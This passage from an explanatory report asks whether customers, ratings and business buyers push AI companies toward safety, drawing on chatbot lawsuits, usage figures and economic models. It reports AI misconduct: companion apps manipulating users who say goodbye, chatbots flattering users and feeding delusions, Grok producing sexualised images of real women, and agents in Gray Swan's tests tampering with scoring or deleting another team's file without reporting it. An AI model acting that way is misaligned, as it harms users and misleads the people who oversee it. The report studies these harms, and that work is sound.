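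But subscriptions reward anything that stops people from cancelling. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If a more flattering chatbot reduces cancellations to 4.5%, those averages rise to about 22 months and $444. The company earns 11% more whether people stayed because the advice was good or because they couldn't bear to lose a friend. Heavy users may also pay for a bigger plan. Sharma and colleagues found that some highly dependent users were distressed about message limits, which companies typically relax for people who pay more.

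The companion apps don't settle whether advertising makes a product more manipulative. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising and were the most often manipulative when users said goodbye, but Chai also carried advertising and was the least often manipulative of the five commercial apps. Replika and Character.AI carried none, and more than a quarter of their replies to goodbyes were manipulative. With so few apps, the differences between them could easily be due to the characters or the underlying models. GPT-4o's return also shows that subscribers can use their power to demand the more flattering product.

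A subscription probably protects people from some padding and pointless notifications. The monthly bill also prompts them to consider whether the product is worth the money, but someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for every decision will probably decide that it is.

### Which harms bring users back

The sixth condition holds for bad advice that visibly fails, such as advice that leads to broken code, lost files, foolish purchases or messages the user soon regrets, because these results give users no reason to return. It mostly holds for physical harm too, since a wrong dose of medicine has no appeal in itself. But it can fail when the user wants a particular answer. Someone who wants to hear that another pill is safe may prefer the chatbot that agrees, at least until they feel the pill's effects.

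Repeat-customer incentives don't protect users from flattering advice about personal conflicts, because the agreement that makes people less willing to apologise also makes them trust the chatbot more. Each case does little damage, but the harm may add up because a great many people ask chatbots for personal advice.

Repeat-customer incentives fail most clearly when users are deluded. A user who believes the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy has a strong reason to return. Ratings of Claude's conversations suggest that such users are pleased, so a company that followed their feedback would make the problem worse.

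Repeat-customer incentives don't protect dependent users, who by definition keep coming back even when a product harms them. It is harder to say how often chatbots cause dependence. Most people in the OpenAI and MIT trial showed very little of it, and heavy use may be a symptom of loneliness as much as a cause.

When users are at risk of self-harm, it is unclear whether a company earns more by protecting them or by pleasing them. Someone in despair may return every night to a chatbot that listens patiently and never suggests telling anyone else. This comfort gets some people through the night but delays the help that others need. The company's usage figures look the same in both cases as long as the user keeps logging in, and they don't show why a user stops.

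## Did users leave AI products that were blamed for harm?

Outsiders can check whether many people stopped using a chatbot after a death or another harm made the news, though they rarely learn why any one person stopped. Character.AI is the most informative case because it was a small company with one product, reporters covered the accusations against it worldwide, and users could easily download similar apps.

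### Character.AI after the first lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Most people first heard of his death that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes later lawsuits by other families, who alleged that chatbots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Setzer's death but denied Garcia's allegations. In January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and four others, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused any of the harm.

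| When | What happened | Usage around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Few people had heard of Setzer's death | 28 million monthly users, the peak |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; the company adds pop-ups about mental health help | 22.6 million downloads in the second half of the year |
| First half of 2025 | Lawsuits continue | 25.4 million downloads; about 20 million monthly users |
| September 2025 | More families sue; a federal inquiry begins | 185.1 million website visits in the month |
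| November 2025 | Open-ended chat ends for under-18s | 181.2 million visits |
| January 2026 | Five settlements; Kentucky sues | 194.4 million visits |
| October 2026 | Bankruptcy | About 21 million accounts in the later sale |

Most of these usage figures come from DemandSage, a website that collects estimates from traffic-tracking firms, so they are rough. Downloads stayed high after the lawsuit. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) estimated that monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in early 2024 to more than 4 million that summer, before the lawsuit. In the first half of 2025, they still averaged about 4.2 million a month.

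But monthly users fell by more than a quarter. DemandSage attributes this to cheaper and better chatbots from other companies. The peak also coincided with the school holidays. Google hired both founders in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Since downloads stayed high while regular use fell, many people must have tried the app and stopped using it. Some may have left because of the news, or because their parents made them, but the totals can't show how many.

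In mid-2025 the company's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told users that one of his top priorities was to make the safety filter "less overbearing", CNN (2025) reported. For example, he said, the filter might block mentions of blood in vampire stories. Anand was also supposed to improve the company's reputation for safety, and a filter that understands context could in principle be both safer and less annoying. Still, the remaining users were asking for fewer interruptions, and he had promised to reduce them.

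In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, citing questions from regulators, according to Fortune (2025). Anand said he hoped games, videos and stories would "bring back under 18s if they do churn", BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reported. He acknowledged that some teenagers might move to other chatbots. Garcia called the company's age checks "meaningless" unless it explained how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Kentucky's attorney general still sued in January, alleging that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation (Kentucky Attorney General (2026)).

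Website visits changed little after the new limits. Visits per day rose from 5.98 million in October to 6.04 million in November, and had reached 6.27 million by January. November's total was lower than October's only because the month is a day shorter. These figures leave out the mobile app, which teenagers may have used more, and don't measure how many minors gave a false age.

Users did complain, mostly about precautions and about the company's attempts to make money. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes the reaction to the age limit. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* reports a revolt on Reddit against advertisements, usage limits, guardrails and a smaller choice of models. The forum gives a one-sided picture of what customers wanted, because people who had left in disgust after reading about a dead teenager would not have been on it, but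 the users who were there were the ones the company could still lose.

### Why the company failed

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two years after Garcia sued. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), so the bankruptcy may not show that market discipline works, even slowly.

Its accounts suggest that the business was failing for a simpler reason: it spent more on computing and staff than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. Even if it had earned that much every month and paid nothing for lawyers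 or rent, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. Its actual losses were $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and each month it spent roughly 35 cents per user on computing and earned at most 27 cents. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller behaves well because each customer brings in a profit. Character.AI lost money on its average user, although subscribers were presumably profitable and investors had once hoped the other users would become so. If the 8 million users it lost after mid-2024 had stayed, at these averages they would have added about $2.1 million a month in revenue and $2.8 million in computing costs.

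The loss of users therefore explains little of the bankruptcy. The limits on minors may have cost some revenue, but the company has said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, and revenue doesn't seem to have collapsed. In 2025 the company expected revenue of about $50 million a year, or $4.2 million a month, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Revenue later peaked above that.

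The lack of new funding mattered more. In 2025 Character.AI was trying to sell itself or raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. Other AI companies also lose money, but they survive because investors keep funding them. Character.AI had lost its founders and stopped building its own large models, and many of its employees quit because they doubted it would last. An investor would also have worried about how much the company might owe to bereaved families. The lawsuits may have hurt the company more by deterring investors than through legal bills, but nobody has published evidence of what investors were thinking. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs in its filings but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them.

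People kept paying for companion chatbots in general. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that these apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier.

Bidders still wanted the Character.AI name. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for the platform in November and raised its bid to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration by the end of the auction, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together, the two bids equal about 5% of investors' 2023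 valuation of the company. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

If the court approves, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s will not transfer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the November contract required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. The seller's promises about privacy and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made none for the period afterwards. Unlike ValuJet, which kept its business but dropped its damaged name, the buyer wants to keep the name without taking on the old claims.

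### ChatGPT kept growing

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. Seven more private lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed in November.

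Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The cases are still in court.

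| Date | Weekly users | What had happened since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | |
| August 2025 | 700 million | OpenAI withdraws its most flattering update |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Raine's parents sue; parental controls arrive |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Seven more lawsuits; automatic age estimates; GPT-4o retires |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | Florida sues |
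| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | Eight more states sue |

The figures come from OpenAI, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* and, for November, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Paying users also increased, from more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users in February to more than 100 million in total by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The $8 plan probably explains much of that increase.

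ChatGPT's growth slowed for a while, from about 50 million new weekly users a month until October 2025 to about 22 million a month until July 2026. The slowdown began within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, but growth then sped up to more than 60 million a month, just as the states were suing. The timing of the slowdown is therefore weak evidence of market discipline, since the same reasoning would imply that the states' lawsuits increased growth.

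OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), citing The Information, attributes the delay to Gemini, Claude and complaints about GPT-5. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. To that extent, the slowdown came from people who disliked a more careful chatbot, as OpenAI's staff feared at the time.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the Raine lawsuit. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages automatically to apply stricter settings to likely minors. It made both changes without any visible loss of users. Customers may still have influenced these decisions, because a sensible company acts before people leave, and the quick response may have reassured some parents. But the fear of losing customers is hard to separate from the fear of losing in court, since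 the same news story causes both.

### Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

The early lawsuits blamed GPT-4o in particular, which was also the model users fought hardest to keep. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, people signed petitions, organised under the hashtag #keep4o and flooded the live chat during a podcast appearance by Sam Altman. Some described the model as a partner or a close friend, and they disliked that it would be retired the day before Valentine's Day.

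OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users a day understates the model's popularity among the people who could choose it, because only paying customers had access by then. With roughly 900 million weekly users, 0.1% is about 900,000 people, or a little under 2% of OpenAI's subscribers at the time. These subscribers were still a small minority, but they had made an effort to keep using an old model.

Many of the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o had good reasons. Some said it helped them through illness or loneliness, and most had surely come to no harm. Losing a companion overnight can also be harmful. But a company that judged its customers' wishes by who threatened to cancel would have kept GPT-4o, and subscribers organised no comparable campaign to remove it. The pressure to remove it came from doctors, journalists, and bereaved families and their lawyers.

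### Grok and victims who were not customers

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

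On 9 January 2026 X restricted most image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The change took about two and a half weeks, far less than any of the lawsuits against Character.AI or OpenAI.

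Grok's users asked for these images, and the product made them. Most of the women in the pictures had nothing they could cancel to punish the company. Some could leave X, but they would lose their own audience there and the pictures would stay up. For nearly a week, the company's main precaution was to charge for the feature, so the people misusing it became paying subscribers.

The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports Similarweb data showing that Grok's monthly American app users rose 117% in a year, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and 31% for Gemini. A yearly figure could hide a dip in January, so this doesn't prove that nobody left. If many users had left, they would have been boycotting Grok out of concern for strangers. Such boycotts happen, but repeat-customer incentives, in their usual form, rely only on customers looking after themselves.

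### When people did leave

People can abandon an app quickly. In January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, asked its users to accept a new privacy policy. Many believed, mostly wrongly, that it would let Facebook read their messages. Telegram, a competitor, said it gained 25 million users in three days, and WhatsApp postponed the change by three months. Most WhatsApp users stayed, because their friends were still there.

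Chatbot users can switch products without persuading their friends to move with them. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense, just after Anthropic refused the department's terms on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, but ChatGPT's total number of users worldwide kept growing.

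EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that traffic from ChatGPT's website to Claude's was still growing by nearly 50% a month in the spring. Even then, when people went straight from ChatGPT to another site, only 3.2% of those visits were to Claude, and many of the people who made them presumably use both.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to ethics or safety. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July 2026, falling from 1.1 million to 181,000, according to Apptopia. So users of general chatbots seem able to switch, which is part of the fourth condition. Switching is harder for users of companion chatbots, because they can't easily take a character and years of shared history to another company.

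Surveys show that ChatGPT use grew while concern about AI stayed high. In Pew Research Center surveys, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%. These figures are weak evidence that people use AI products they consider unsafe, because the worried half and the third who had used ChatGPT may be largely different people, and someone can worry about jobs or elections without fearing for their own safety.

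Experiments that follow the same people are more convincing. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) found that MIT students readily gave up their friends' email addresses for a pizza, including students who said they cared about privacy.

Users also have a sensible reason to stay. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users causes 100 deaths a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the total harm is $1.42 billion a year. But each user's average risk is one in ten million, and avoiding it is worth only $1.42 a year. Users have little reason to switch to a worse chatbot for that amount, especially if they use it for spreadsheets and believe, probably correctly, that their own risk is much lower than average. Customers can therefore all act reasonably and still put almost no pressure on the company to prevent a very large harm.

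### What it would take to know

Timing alone can't show how many people left because of a reported harm, since other events in the same weeks could also have reduced use. ChatGPT's web traffic fell in November and December 2025, just after the seven lawsuits, and then recovered in January, according to Fortune (2026). But Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and students had gone home for Christmas. Apptopia found that American use of chatbot apps other than Copilot fell 13.9% between May and August 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, but schools also closed for the summer.

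Rapid growth also hides departures. When ChatGPT was gaining 50 million weekly users a month, it could have lost 5 million people over a lawsuit and replaced them in three days. Much smaller losses would matter to OpenAI. If about 11,800 subscribers have to leave over a death before the lost revenue matches the value of preventing it, nobody could tell from public figures whether they did. Suppose 5% of OpenAI's 100 million paying users, or 5 million people, cancel in an ordinary month. If that number varies by just 1% from month to month, the variation is 50,000 people. ChatGPT's growth therefore rules out a mass exodus, but it doesn't show that reported deaths had no effect on revenue.

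Daily cancellations would be much more informative, particularly around an unexpected news story. Researchers could compare them with cancellations at Claude and Gemini on the same days, much as in the event studies of car recalls. They could also compare cancellations between states. Eight states sued on the same day, so local coverage was probably heavier there than in neighbouring states. If cancellations rose more in Iowa than in Illinois, the lawsuit would be the likely reason. The difference would understate the full effect, since people in Illinois also read national news.

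Character.AI's records could separate the effect of bad publicity from that of the age limit. Users who gave their age as 17 or 18 saw the same headlines, but only the younger group lost open-ended chat. A short survey of people closing their accounts would also help explain why they leave, though those who feel embarrassed or have become seriously ill are unlikely to fill it in.

Totals also don't show whether the people who leave are the ones in danger or cautious people who were never at much risk. OpenAI already estimates how many of its users show signs of psychosis or unusually strong attachment, so it could presumably check whether these users cancel sooner or later than everyone else. If they stay longer, publicity about harm may leave the company with a more vulnerable group of customers than before.

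## Could safety ratings and competition let users discipline AI companies?

Restaurants in Los Angeles lost no measurable business over dirty kitchens until the county made them post hygiene grades in their windows. Chatbot users might also reward safety if they saw a grade when choosing a product. But the grade would have to reflect the replies they would actually get, and a chatbot is harder to grade accurately than a kitchen.

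### Why users can't judge safety from experience

Chatbot reviews are less informative than restaurant reviews. Diners who order the same soup get much the same soup, but a chatbot's reply depends on how someone words a question, on their earlier conversations and partly on chance. Someone who wants spreadsheet formulas and someone who suspects the neighbours of spying get such different replies that neither can learn much from the other's review.

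The products also change quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Companies also change chatbots without releasing a new model. When OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions in April 2025, any safety grade from the day before would have been out of date.

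Rare harms are the hardest to notice. Suppose one chatbot seriously harms the user in one conversation in 100,000, and a competing chatbot does so in one in a million. Among people who have 1,000 conversations a year, about 99% of the first chatbot's users would go a year without such a harm, compared with 99.9% of the competitor's. Even professional testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that a chatbot's rate is below one in 100,000.

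Even users who know which product is safer may not switch. A chatbot that has saved months of notes about someone's work, health and family will often give better answers than a new one, at least at first. Avoiding a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of death is worth about $1.42 a year. If giving a new chatbot the same information takes an hour, and the user values that hour at $20, switching takes about 14 years to pay off. A company can therefore let its product get somewhat worse before its customers have a reason to leave.

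Some companies let people import their saved memories from a competitor, which makes switching easier, but an import doesn't carry over an AI companion's personality. Ratings are probably most useful to people who haven't started using a product, and to parents choosing one for a child, because attachment grows with use.

### What the existing ratings measure

App stores already show star ratings, but as in online drug markets, customers can rate only what they notice. Safety ratings are meant to avoid this weakness by having testers examine the product.

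Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 tests, whose questions it keeps private so that companies can't train their models on them. Press coverage focused on how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the testers ran every version of a scenario five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, without reporting it.

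| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan. With only 25 scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the one between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's three models differ so much that a buyer learns very little from the name Gemini, and many users don't know which model is answering them.

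Agent cheating differs from harm to a user. An agent that fakes a result may waste a programmer's afternoon, while a chatbot that never cheats at a task could still feed someone's delusions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly from websites popular with programmers. Only 6% concern cheating, compared with 9% for sycophancy and 17% for destructive actions such as deleting files. Nearly four fifths of the incidents caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from. Nobody verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them. The true share of cheating may also be higher, because people can only report cheating they have noticed.

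Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer people against their own interests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns, where lower is better. These tests are closer than the cheating test to the harms that ordinary chatbot users face, but they got much less attention.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rates how risky chatbots are for children. In 2025 it called Character.AI and other companion apps an unacceptable risk for under-18s. That September it rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers high risk. It had earlier rated ChatGPT moderate risk and Claude, which is meant for adults, minimal risk.

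Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. Clinicians first ranked 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer might be, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not distinguish well between intermediate levels of risk. Gemini was by far the least likely to answer directly, and even avoided harmless questions about suicide statistics.

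Gemini therefore looked like the most cautious chatbot in this study, but less than two weeks later Common Sense rated it a high risk to children. Both results could be right, because the tests measured different things, but a parent who saw both might not know what to do. McBain and colleagues also asked single questions, whereas the lawsuits over suicides describe months-long conversations. The companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

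### Did better-rated products gain users?

No published study seems to have tested whether a good safety rating brings a chatbot more users, and Gray Swan's tracker is only days old. The available user and visit totals show no sign of such an effect. The Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in roughly the year after Common Sense rated the app's versions for young people high risk. Visits to Character.AI's website were rising nine months after it was rated unacceptable. Claude did well in the ratings and also grew, but its best-known surge followed a dispute over military contracts.

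These totals can't rule out an effect, since Gemini might have grown even faster with a better rating. An app store could test for one by showing safety grades to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two groups download.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people would reward an honest AI adviser if they could recognise one. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), experts competed to treat customers who couldn't tell whether they had a big problem or a small one. The expensive treatment cured both, but the cheap one cured only the small problem, so an expert could profit by charging for the expensive treatment and providing the cheap one. Experts could let an AI model decide for them, and in some versions they chose whether it pursued their own profit or the best overall result. Experts whose AI pursued the best overall result easily beat the selfish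 ones when customers could see that choice, but the gains disappeared when customers couldn't see it.

Customers in the experiment could trust what they saw because the researchers controlled it. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT also describes what its AI pursues, but users can't check it themselves and would need someone they trust to do so.

### The case for certification

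*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certificates. It compares the AI market to Akerlof's used-car "market for lemons", because companies that invest in safety can't prove it. Asking companies to disclose their products' faults doesn't solve this, because disclosure gives evidence to competitors and people who might sue, which puts honest companies at a disadvantage to silent ones.

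Researchers who compared ten existing standards, laws and tools judged that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gave the public a strong signal. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefited its users. The researchers propose that an outside body should examine products in use, keep checking them after release and award certificates at several levels, as the LEED scheme does for green buildings. The lowest level would rely on test results and incident records that many companies already keep, while higher levels would require evidence that the product benefits users.

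Checking products in use improves on testing models in a laboratory, because memory, personality and age checks all affect what a user gets. Requiring evidence of benefit is riskier, because flattering chatbots will do well if certifiers accept thumbs-up ratings or satisfaction surveys. Randomised trials would provide better evidence, but they would need to last weeks or months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

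Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a certificate may change little if buyers care more about price and convenience. They want purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing to take the certificate into account, because the people making those decisions have a reason to read it.

### Who pays the certifier?

The main weakness of certification is that whoever pays the certifier may influence the result. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers with no conflict of interest and concede that the AI industry could capture them, but say little about who would pay them. Usually the company that wants the certificate pays. This arrangement works for kosher food because buyers look for the agency's symbol, but chatbot users don't yet look for one.

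Safety ratings would probably be more reliable if AI companies didn't choose and pay their own raters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but they would have little reason to do so unless a law or their biggest customers required it.

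Evaluators need money from AI companies, but they also need access to models and internal records, which a company can refuse for the next evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the companies they examine. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's more detailed rules still have large gaps. For instance, they don't cover pending job offers, they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and they can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access.

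Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It names Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other business.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it. METR, a non-profit, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 and published a review that month that found serious gaps in the evidence in one of the company's risk reports. The review covered catastrophic risks rather than everyday ones, such as Claude giving lonely people bad advice. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, specialises in biological threats. Better rules on independence would therefore do little for ordinary users unless somebody also pays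 evaluators to study the harms those users face.

### When two companies make one product

Many AI products come from two companies. A travel agency's chatbot or a small companion app often runs on a model from a large provider, so either company could make it safer and each might leave the job to the other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider selling to several competing firms. Events happen in this order:

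1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Accidents, such as wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firm money through a damaged reputation or fines. A firm's cost per sale is

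**a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β**

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the provider's safety training data and *k* is the firm's own. The penalty for accidents is *b*, and *β* describes how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to each firm's business than the firm's own data.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Those sales benefit the firm but add nothing to the industry's total, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. For example, suppose there are five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and *β* equals 1. If the provider does little, each firm collects about 50% more safety data than would be best for their joint profits.

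But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. In the same example, each of five firms invests about 17% less in safety than each of two firms would, because each sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, because it bargains over the fee after doing the work. With equal bargaining power, a flat subscription fee and *ρ* = 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains with it separately. As long as the firms add their own training, they make up the shortfall, so the product is no less safe but costs more to make.

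Firms can provide more safety than would maximise industry profit and still provide too little for users. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, and the model assumes that a firm pays for its accidents. If customers trace only one accident in 20 to the firm, and no legal penalty makes up the difference, the penalty *b* falls to a twentieth of its original value. With *β* at 1, firms then cut their safety data to about 22% of what it was, and accidents become about 4.5 times as common.

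The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less appealing, so it can't represent a chatbot that keeps users by flattering them. It leaves out catastrophes, treats all the firms as alike and assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out. Tsoy suggests that the results would be similar with several providers if switching between them were costly for firms. This extension applies to a travel agency changing providers, but it doesn't cover a person leaving an AI companion.

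### Can a weak safety rule make products less safe?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule can backfire if it applies only to the app maker selling the finished product. In the paper's model, an AI provider and the app maker agree how to split the revenue, then the provider invests in safety, and then the app maker invests more.

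Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. The table applies the paper's simplest formulas to these numbers.

| Rule | Provider adds | App maker adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
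| App must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.80m | $0.16m |
| Provider must reach 0.6, app 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84m | $0.84m |

Under the weak rule, the provider can stop investing because it knows the app maker has to reach 0.8. The app maker complies because a small profit is better than none, and the product ends up less safe than it was without a rule. When the rule covers both companies, the product becomes safer and both earn more, because each was willing to do extra work if it could rely on the other to do the same.

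Minimum standards can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, but they don't in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simpler costs and lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it bargains, so it earns a lower fee if its AI model is worse. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies have already fixed the provider's share, so it keeps that share even if it does nothing. Tsoy's version seems closer to a large firm choosing among finished AI models, but nobody has tested either economic model against real contracts.

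Both models rely on the assumption that safety makes companies money. In the simple version that Laufer and colleagues analyse, revenue rises with every improvement in safety, as if customers could see each improvement and were willing to pay for it. That is more plausible when the customers are other businesses.

### Business buyers

Suppose a company's 10,000 employees each have 1,000 conversations a year with a chatbot. If serious harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the company will have about 100 cases a year, or about ten with a product ten times safer. A company that keeps records could detect that difference, though an individual user could not. It can also run its own tests before buying. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan's tracker is partly meant to help businesses judge the risks of particular models.

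A customer paying $20 a month for each of 10,000 employees is worth $2.4 million a year, which gives an AI company reason to negotiate. The customer can ask for compensation if something goes wrong, the right to inspect records, and notice before the product changes. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also choose a dated version that stays the same until the company retires it. Those using a dated version of GPT-4o in April 2025 never received the update that made the model more flattering to ChatGPT's users.

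Large buyers can impose a standard without a law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. It is voluntary, but it spread because business customers began refusing suppliers that hadn't passed an independent audit. However, the suppliers usually choose and pay their auditors, a weakness that also worries critics of AI evaluation.

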